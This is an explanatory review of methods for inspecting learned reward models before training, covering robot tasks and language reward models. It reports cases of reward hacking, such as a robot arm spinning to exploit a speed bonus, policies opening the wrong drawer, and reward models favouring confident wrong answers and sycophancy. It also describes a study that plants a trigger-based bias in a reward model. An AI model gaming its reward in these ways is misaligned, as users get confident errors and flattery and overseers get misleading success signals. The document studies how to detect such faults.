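Saliency maps and hand-made inputs detect changes in a reward's output, but these changes may not affect behavior. For example, rescaling a reward changes every output without changing the best policy. Swapping the scores of the best and second-best outcomes does change the best policy, even if the two scores are nearly equal. Existing tools treat all changes in output as equally important, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the main reason the tools predict behavior so poorly.

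The learned reward in TwoGoals shows how a large change in output can be harmless. Suppose that it is exactly 0 when the agent reaches a goal and −c otherwise, for some small positive c. This equals c times the true reward, minus c at every step:

R_learned = c·R_true − c.

Multiplying by c is a positive rescaling. Subtracting c at every step is potential shaping with a constant potential Φ = c/(1 − γ), since γΦ − Φ = −c. The learned reward would therefore be equivalent to the true one on the transitions that can occur in TwoGoals, provided that the agent cannot end an episode early. The actual outputs only approximate these values, but this near-equivalence is probably why the policies did so well.

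The agreement is lucky, because the agent can hide a goal block in TwoGoals only by covering it. Michaud and colleagues imagine an environment with an added object that deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. If the agent touched it at step 10 of a 50-step episode, the learned reward would be about 1 for each of the remaining 40 steps, while the true return would be 0. They did not build this environment, but the hand-made grid without a goal indicates what would happen there. Inspection had found a real fault in the reward, which is a false alarm only in environments where nothing can delete a goal.

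*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addresses the problem of harmless changes by searching for the simplest equivalent reward and viewing that instead of the original. This removed artificial shaping from true rewards, but learned rewards remained noisy, probably because they contained real errors.

Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag many irrelevant differences along with the major ones. But they warn that the methods can miss a problem and could give engineers a false sense of security. A developer who finds nothing wrong may not have made the inputs that would reveal a problem.

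### When the alarm is real

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks where the learned rewards produced bad policies. The robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each reward network learned from 52,326 comparisons and ranked between 93% and 98% of unseen pairs correctly. But policies trained on these rewards succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward.

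In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 under that reward, and the policy trained on the true reward averaged 3.4 under the same learned reward. The first policy maximized the learned reward by folding the arm and spinning it as fast as possible, so weak policy training doesn't explain the failures.

A gradient map helped explain why. The reward rose slightly with the speed of each joint, because fast movement and high reward happened to be weakly correlated in the training data. The slope was small, but a spinning arm reaches speeds far outside the normal range. Suppose a reward adds 0.02 for each unit of speed and subtracts 1 for each unit of distance from the target, which is never more than 1 away. If speeds in the training data stay below 5, speed adds at most 0.1, and distance appears 50 times more important on a gradient map. But an arm spinning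 at a speed of 200 gets 4 points per step from speed, more than it could gain by slowing down to reach the target, which adds at most 1 point per step.

The size of a gradient is therefore misleading unless we also know how much the input can vary. Tien and colleagues got that range from rollouts of the policy they had already trained. Before training, someone reading the same gradient map might well have dismissed the gradient as noise. A hand-made input with an extreme joint speed would have been an easy way to expose its effect.

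The feeding reward had a similar fault. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Positions behind the person's head make the signed difference negative, so the network scored them even higher than the mouth. Here too, one hand-made input with the spoon behind the head would have revealed the fault, if someone had thought to try it.

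High accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal the problem in any of these tasks, but accuracy on the right data may be more informative. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes *ReCouPLe*, a method that learns from people's reasons as well as their choices. In simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the rewards' accuracy on data unlike their training data correlated at 0.92 with the success of the policies trained on those rewards. This suggests that inspection can predict a policy's success quite well when the test inputs break the false association. However, the researchers knew which associations to break, and a developer looking for an unknown fault does not.

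### Comparing two ways of acting

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) generates examples automatically instead of having a person edit pictures by hand. The method takes a short stretch of a rollout and produces an alternative that begins in the same state but continues with different actions. A person then sees both, with the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight ahead receives 4, while one that swerves toward the other lane receives 2. The viewer might conclude that the reward penalizes swerving.

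A search algorithm chooses the pairs using six criteria, such as how much the two rewards differ, how similar the two stretches otherwise are, and how short they are. The method generates the alternative stretch by running the environment with different actions, so it always shows something that could happen. This makes the examples easier to interpret but limits what they can reveal. In CoinFlipGoal, no sequence of actions leads to a grid without a goal block, so this method could never have produced the example that exposed the fault.

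Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations in a gridworld representing a burning building, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward from 1,000 expert demonstrations, then trained a second neural network on 800 explanations to stand in for a human viewer. This network received 46 hand-chosen features of each stretch, such as the average distance from an object, and predicted the learned reward of stretches it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they explained at most about 36% of the variation. Randomly generated explanations led to a much lower correlation. The most important criterion was a large difference in reward within each pair.

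The explanations therefore contain usable information about the reward, but the experiment doesn't show how useful they would be in practice, because it covered one learned reward in one environment and involved no people. A person who can predict a reward must still notice where it differs from what they want. The method also starts with rollouts of a policy trained on the learned reward. The technique that Wehner and colleagues used to learn the reward produces such a policy as a by-product, but for a reward fitted to comparisons, a developer might first have to do the training run that inspection was supposed to avoid.

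### Rewards in a readable form

It may be easier to learn a reward in a form that people can read than to explain a network afterward. Kalra and Brown used decision trees, which assign each situation a reward based on a few branching questions. They tried one on CartPole, where a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. The true reward is 1 if the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the center, and 0 otherwise. Plots of the tree's three decisions showed that it rewarded small pole angles but had no clear limit on the cart's position. The tree was trained on comparisons of random behavior, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the permitted range.

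A policy trained on this reward still performed well from the usual starting positions near the center, which Kalra and Brown call "silent misalignment". Reading the tree revealed a fault that would matter only if the cart came near the edge of the track. But Kalra and Brown knew the true rule, so they knew a limit was missing. Someone who didn't know it would have had to notice that a rule was missing, which is harder than noticing a strange one.

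*GRACE* (2025) goes further and uses a language model to write the learned reward as program code. Its reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a list of bonuses and penalties on numbered features of the state, and some lines have comments in plain English. One comment wrongly describes a bonus for negative values of feature 0. The code on that line adds 2·min(0, x₀), which penalizes them. Trying a single value is enough to find the error, since the line lowers the reward by 2 when the feature is −1.

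Other recent work still extracts explanations from trained networks. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) infers travelers' patterns of behavior from the policy network and their preferences from the reward network.

For the large models that now score robots from camera images, researchers can choose revealing recordings instead of drawing inputs by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) compares these models' scores during a recording with a reference for the actual state of the task. In one recording, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, so the reference returns to zero. Scores from two general-purpose models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, kept rising, and Opus's ended at full progress. Scores from several specialized reward models fell at the release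 but then rose again, and only VLAC-Cut's ended near zero.

A developer who tested only that recording would choose VLAC-Cut. In another recording, a robot fails three times to put flowers in a vase before two of them stay, and VLAC-Cut's score rose through every failure. Both versions of another model, Robo-Dopamine, lowered their scores after each failure and ended near the reference value of 0.5. A third test used two camera views of the same successful execution, in which a robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer and closes it. Most of the models gave credit when shown the view from the front, but not when shown the view from the robot's wrist, where the drawer front hid the placement.

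## Testing language reward models with matched pairs of answers

Text is much easier to edit than a recording of a robot. Changing one sentence takes seconds, and a chatbot could still plausibly give the edited answer, whereas a CoinFlipGoal grid with no goal in it is unrealistic. Scoring an answer takes a single pass through the reward network, so developers can score thousands of edited answers with far less compute than they would need to train a policy.

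### The same answer with and without a hedge

The basic tool is the matched pair, two inputs that are alike except in one feature. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a reward model gives these scores, invented here for illustration:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer is Canberra. | 3.0 |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra. | 1.0 |
| The answer is Sydney. | 1.5 |
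| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Sydney. | −0.5 |

The two Canberra answers form a matched pair, and the hedge lowers the score by 2 points. That alone is not a fault, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say in *One Bias After Another* that a capable reward model should rank the direct correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. The scores above break this order twice. "The answer is Sydney" scores half a point above the hedged Canberra answer, which amounts to a 62% preference for the wrong answer under the Bradley-Terry formula. The direct Sydney answer also scores higher than the hedged Sydney answer, so the reward favors confident mistakes over cautious ones.

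Matched pairs also avoid some of the false alarms that made saliency maps hard to interpret. When a whole answer counts as one action and the episode ends after it, potential shaping adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt. Neither shaping nor rescaling can change which answer scores higher, so a wrong ranking is a real fault in the reward.

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard, because a language model that rewrites the answer may also improve or damage it in other ways. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test for a bias toward the word "AI", in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without. The reward model gave the answer with the word a higher score in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models more often gave the higher score to the answer without the word, so the bias was probably specific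 to the first reward model rather than a result of the answers with the word being better.

### Hedged and long answers in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, and four newer ones. Three of the newer models come from Skywork, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The researchers measured how often the correct answer outscored a wrong one on four sets of questions about math, general knowledge and reasoning, then repeated the test with a hedge in front of the correct answer.

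Hedging lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with a drop of 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models. On multiple-choice math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. Adding a hedge to a wrong answer raised its score in only 0.7% of cases. Training a policy to maximize this reward would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

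To test for a length bias, Fein and colleagues needed long and short answers that were equally correct. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each of a set of grade-school math problems 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The same model then wrote a longer version of the correct solution. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. If length didn't matter, both correct versions would beat the incorrect solution equally often. The last column shows the result after a correction described below.

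| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and its 83.7% came from rewarding length. The four newer models penalized length. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the well-known preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. Some of the drop could also be due to poor rewriting, since a small model wrote the long versions. Even so, a developer who assumed that reward models favor length and added a standard length penalty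 would probably have made the newer models worse.

### Removing a bias from the activations

A matched pair can also help locate a bias inside the network. As a reward model reads an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the last list determines the score. Fein and colleagues collected these final activations for many examples with a feature, such as hedging, and many without it. If the two averages are m₊ and m₋, the direction that separates them is

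p = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖.

This direction is called a difference-of-means probe. To correct the reward, they subtract the part of each activation h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, the subtraction removes that part entirely. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the score was the first minus half the second. A direct answer with activation (5, 3) would score 3.5, and its hedged version with activation (5, 5) would score 2.5. If hedging affects only the second number, then p = (0, 1), and the correction sets that number to 0. Both answers now score 5. The correction would also delete anything else the second number encoded, such as whether the answer was correct.

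The correction worked well for hedging. The average penalty in each model moved to between −3.6 and 1.8 percentage points. On questions that a reward model ranked correctly, it still usually scored direct answers above hedged ones, as it should. The length correction brought three of the newer models much closer to their accuracy on concise answers, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model returned to chance accuracy because it had no useful signal left without its length bias. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% after the length correction, so neither did much general damage. In some models, the method also reduced a bias toward answers in certain positions in a list.

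The correction failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. To test this, Fein and colleagues added the user's guess to the prompt. On questions that the reward models otherwise ranked correctly, a wrong guess made them favor the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The correction reduced this for Skywork-Qwen-8B on one set of questions, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model otherwise got wrong, a correct guess now helped in only 16.8% of cases, down from 57.0%. Agreement with the user and useful information from the user apparently share a direction, so the correction removed both. The researchers also found that scores correlated weakly with the writing styles of particular language models, and they don't expect removing a single direction to fix that.

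The inspector has to name the bias and supply examples of it before building a probe. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons instead, but it also starts from a list of five biases. Removing one bias may also push training toward another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

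Researchers can find biases they haven't guessed in advance by scoring every possible answer, if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text such as a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

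Two reward models from the same developer produced different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma put versions of "love" near the top, while the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first. More troubling, the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below "jihadists" and almost all fragments of computer code. The researchers suggest that names of minority groups appear too often in the unsafe answers that people reject, so the reward model learns to penalize the names themselves.

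A one-word reply to an odd question is weak evidence of prejudice, because no group of people is a natural answer. Comparison with human judgments strengthens the case. On a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 items, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but the gap is large enough to justify further testing, perhaps with matched sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

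The search is complete only for single tokens, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens gives about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used gradients to guide the search and found high-scoring strings full of emojis and broken grammar. An inspector still has to choose a revealing prompt and recognize a strange ranking, but doesn't have to guess the bias beforehand.

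The difference between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It used 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists associate with either agency (such as "success") or communion (such as "friends"). When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower.

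The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, using the formula for training with a penalty in reverse. If training turns a starting policy π₀ into π, the reward that would explain the change is

r = β·log(π/π₀) + constant.

They took Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, and weighted the result so that tokens neither model was likely to produce would not dominate. "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" ranked second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. The difference therefore existed before anyone trained a reward model.

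Training on human comparisons reduced the gap but did not always remove it. The team trained reward models from both starting points with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. These scores partly reflect the developer's choice of language model instead of the preferences of the people the reward is supposed to represent, which matters even if preferring "freedom" to "love" is hardly a fault in itself.

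### Finding candidate faults in ordinary answers

Nobody can score every full-length answer, so other methods have a language model look for patterns in a sample. In Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), one language model reads answers with their scores and suggests features that might raise the reward. Other language models write matched pairs to test each suggestion, and new suggestions build on the most promising suggestions so far. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but a separate judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the answer without it.

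Wang and colleagues applied this to the same Skywork-Llama-8B model and found 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward. The language model then tried repeated words, which lowered it further, and extra spaces, which raised it. More worryingly, when questions asked about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average. The method can start only from features that appear in the sample, and it found biases for just 7 of 20 topics, so others probably remain.

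*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain one reward model's scores. This explainer reads two answers to the same prompt, along with which one scored higher, and proposes features that could account for the difference. A rewriting model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, adding the feature should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. The explainer learns from the proposals that pass both tests.

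One example asks for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave 4.8 to an answer that worked through several steps and 2.4 to one that only stated a result. The explainer proposed that showing the steps made the difference. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long answer lowered its score by 3.6. But both answers were wrong, since the long one gives v = 24, the short one gives v = 4, and the correct value is −1. Showing the steps is usually good, so the explanation doesn't reveal a fault unless someone notices that the rewarded steps lead to a wrong result.

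To look for faults, He and colleagues took 50 answer pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, tested the resulting explanations and had a language model group and filter them. Six candidates remained:

- padding an answer with text that adds little;
- using polished or technical wording;
- repeating details from the user's question;
- mentioning related topics nobody asked about;
- sounding more assertive;
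- adding precise statements of uncertainty.

For example, the edited answers change "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy", or add that the estimate comes with roughly 80–90% confidence. A percentage can sound expert in a way that "I'm not entirely sure" does not, so the last candidate may be consistent with the penalty for hedging. The two studies also tested different reward models.

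These are only possible faults. About 45% of proposals from the strongest version of the explainer for this reward model passed both tests on new answer pairs, compared with 38% of proposals from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. He and colleagues tried to repair the reward model by adding the six features to answers people had rejected and training it to keep scoring those answers lower. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the faults.

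*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) summarizes a reward model as a written grading guide. A language model drafts guides, another model uses them to compare answers, and training favors the guides whose results best match the reward model's. For a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, a leading guide gave credit for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them, and for a confident tone that accepts the user's premise. The method found these preferences without anyone having to suspect them in advance. But the guides agreed with that reward model on only about 76% of new comparisons, so they could easily miss a rare fault.

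### Whether a trained policy acquires the fault

None of these groups confirmed that a policy trained on the reward acquired the faults they found. Fein et al. say they did not examine this. In their closest test, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a math problem, and the length correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Christian et al. wrote in 2025 that the effect of training remained unclear, and in 2026 inferred an effect from the highest-scoring words. He et al. retrained the reward model but report no policy training. Sodhi et al. call for tests that trace how a change in the reward affects the policy's behavior.

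Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so unlike what it normally writes. Suppose the starting policy puts three spaces between words in one answer per billion, the extra spaces add 0.41 to the reward, and β = 0.1. By the formula for training with a penalty, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by e⁴·¹, or about 60, which still leaves fewer than one in ten million. But chatbots give both hedged and direct answers all the time, so even a small difference in reward can change how often each appears.

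*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) directly measures how much of a bias planted in a reward model carries over to the policy trained on it. The researchers trained the reward model to favor a certain kind of response when a document contained a trigger, then compared its scores for the same response with and without the trigger. The difference was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. In the trained policy, the corresponding effect was about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% and 23% as large. The paper attributes the reduction to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a weaker penalty might have let more of the bias through.

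## Scoring the starting policy's own rollouts before training

Before training, a developer can estimate which faults a policy is likely to acquire by recording rollouts of the starting policy, scoring them with the candidate reward and seeing which kinds of behavior score well. This is still direct inspection, but the coverage distribution (the situations on which someone examines the reward and how often each occurs) comes from the policy's own behavior instead of an inspector's guesses.

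### Which outcomes grow

The formula for training with a penalty predicts what will happen to each kind of behavior. Sort the rollouts into outcomes, such as opening the right drawer, opening the wrong drawer and everything else, and let p₀(c) be the share of outcome c under the starting policy. Training multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the new share is

p(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[exp(r/β) | c] / E₀[exp(r/β)].

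E₀ is the average over the starting policy's rollouts, and "| c" restricts it to those with outcome c. When β is large, optimization is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If r̄_c is the mean reward of outcome c and r̄ is the mean reward of all rollouts, then

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean and less common if it is below. A bad outcome that scores above the mean can therefore become more common even if good outcomes score higher.

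Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. They consider two outcomes, agreeing and correcting the user. If the model agrees with probability p, the change in that probability is approximately

p(1 − p) · (r̄_agree − r̄_correct)/β.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 5, a model that agrees half the time would agree about 5 percentage points more often, while one that agrees 1% of the time would increase by only 0.2 points.

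Strong optimization can reverse the prediction, because exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 10. Agreeing answers average only 0.5, so weak training makes them rarer. But with β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) is about 1,100 for agreeing answers and 2.7 for corrections. If the two were equally common at the start, nearly every answer would agree with the user after training.

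Sometimes training can make an outcome more common only by replacing certain other rollouts. The outcome must then outscore those rollouts rather than the overall mean.

### Working through the drawer example

Luo and colleagues applied the rule to the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer more often as it also learned to open the right one. Their main reward model, Robometer, looks at eight frames from a recording along with the instruction "open the middle drawer", and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. Before training, they ran the starting policy 512 times and used the simulator's record of the drawers to label each outcome. Successes made up 17.2% of the rollouts and wrong-drawer openings 14.1%. The mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer openings and 0.32 overall, so the remaining failures must have averaged about

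(0.32 − 0.172 × 0.64 − 0.141 × 0.61) / 0.687 ≈ 0.18.

Both successes and wrong-drawer openings score well above 0.32, so the rule predicts that both will become more common and other failures less common. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose every rollout scored exactly its outcome's mean and 1/β were 2. The weights would then be e^1.28 ≈ 3.6 for successes, e^1.22 ≈ 3.4 for wrong-drawer openings and e^0.36 ≈ 1.4 for other failures.

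| Outcome | Share before training | Mean reward | Share by this calculation | Measured share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 30% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47% | 47.6% |

The measured shares are averages over five training runs, in which successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. The close match is partly due to the choice of 1/β. Luo and colleagues did a fairer calculation, using each rollout's actual score and choosing β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. It predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points, close to the average of 10.0 over eight runs. Its prediction for wrong-drawer openings was too low, at 7.2 points against an average of 10.2, perhaps because full training also creates new behavior.

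The learned reward caused the fault. When the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

### Why accuracy and rising success missed the fault

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's rollouts was 0.850, which looks respectable. But only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, were wrong-drawer openings. Robometer could barely tell these from successes, with an AUROC of 0.539, while it separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

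0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

The large number of easy failures therefore hid the poor result on the hard ones. With a second starting policy, Robometer scored wrong-drawer openings above successes more often than not, but its overall AUROC across the policies in that study was still 0.813.

The rising success rate did not reveal the fault because successes and wrong-drawer openings both increased mainly by replacing other failures. Luo and colleagues compared the same 512 test situations before and after each of five training runs from the second starting policy. Across the five runs, 302 of the other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, and 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes.

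To help explain the scores, the researchers rescored the same recordings with the instruction "open the top drawer". Recordings in which the robot opened the middle drawer should have scored lower, but their average rose from 0.68 to 0.75. With the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. Robometer's scores apparently depend on whether the instruction is to open a drawer, but not on which drawer it names. This explains the fault, but only the rollouts show how often the robot opens the wrong drawer and what other behavior those openings compete with.

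### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues explained the drawer result only after training on Robometer, so they tested the rule on a new task. A simulated robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position, and kept choosing the same position when the researchers swapped the cubes. Stacking the decoy therefore happens instead of stacking the target, and the rule has to compare those two outcomes.

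Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would make decoy stacks more common, and their share rose from 20% to 69%. They then swapped the cubes, putting the target in the second position, and predicted that decoy stacks would not increase. Their share fell from 18% to zero.

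The second prediction depended on which rollouts the decoy stacks were compared with. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, while target stacks averaged 0.73 and all rollouts averaged 0.34. Comparing decoy stacks with all rollouts would have raised a false alarm. To apply the rule correctly, a developer needs to know how the policy makes its choices as well as how the reward scores them.

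The full check consists of running the starting policy, labeling each outcome, scoring the rollouts and comparing the means. The table lists all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues compared the check's prediction with the result of training. "Repaired" means that the reward was changed as described below. The comparison mean covers all rollouts in the drawer task but only target stacks in the stacking task.

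| Task and reward | Mean for wrong object | Comparison mean | Prediction | Wrong-object share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | grows (made afterward) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | grows (made afterward) | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | grows | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training method | 0.70 | 0.63 | grows | 14% → 25% |
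| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no growth | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favored position | 0.67 | 0.55 | grows | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in favored position | 0.52 | 0.73 | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys mixed | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no growth | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no growth | 20% → 0% |

The researchers made nine predictions, seven of them before training, and all nine held when they compared each reward with training on the true outcome. The cases are not fully independent, since they cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy. The swapped cubes are the most convincing evidence, because a small change to the scene reversed both the prediction and the result.

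Luo and colleagues also tested the size of the predicted changes in a simpler form of training, where the policy could change how often it used each of 24 fixed noise sequences that determined its movements, but could not learn new movements. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. In the drawer settings, the measured change correlated at 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-drawer mean and the overall mean, but at only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer openings.

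Some of these runs also showed the effect of strong optimization. As the policy in one run settled on the highest-scoring sequences, it went from opening the wrong drawer in 8 of 64 attempts to 54, and its successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer watching the success rate would have noticed that failure.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts of the starting policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Someone has to label the outcomes, either with a simulator or by watching recordings, and think of "wrong drawer" as a separate outcome. If every rollout were labeled only as a success or a failure, the mean scores would be 0.64 for successes and about 0.25 for failures, and the reward would look fine.

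### Real robots and a repaired reward

Luo and colleagues ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for the policies trained on each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's true measure. Robometer gave the starting policy's real recordings a mean score of 0.10 overall, but 0.59 when the policy opened the wrong drawer. The check would therefore have flagged the same problem using real video, although nobody has tested its prediction by training on the physical robot.

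To repair the reward, the researchers tried to remove any credit the robot got for moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, a program restored the recorded scene, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the top drawer instead of the middle one, the new frames showed the middle drawer closed and the top drawer in its original position.

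Before training on this reward, the researchers used it to rescore the starting policy's rollouts. The mean score for wrong-drawer openings fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. After training, successes rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings rose by 1.9 points, which was not significant. On the real robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as the policies trained on the original Robometer reward. In the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82%.

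Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler repair gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimeter. On the drawer task, the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so these would have earned no reward under the simpler rule. After training with that rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. Scoring the 88 successes under the rule before training would have revealed the problem. The repair that worked requires a simulator that can move objects back, so it is not available for rewards trained on real recordings alone.

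### Best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training

Best-of-N selection applies optimization pressure without training a policy. For each prompt, a developer draws N answers from the starting policy, scores them with the learned reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reading the selected answers gives the developer some idea of what training on the reward would encourage, without having to choose categories to look for beforehand.

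Suppose one answer in a hundred contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores these answers above all others. The selected answer then contains an invented citation if any of the N samples does, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is 15% for N = 16 and 92% for N = 256, so raising N has a similar effect to lowering β.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* offers some theoretical support for the comparison. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that in a simplified setting, the distribution of selected answers approaches the best policy for the penalized objective. A standard formula for the divergence from the starting policy is

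KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 4.5 for N = 256. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be far smaller. For example, if the starting policy has only two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. The formula is therefore an unreliable way to match a value of N to a training run.

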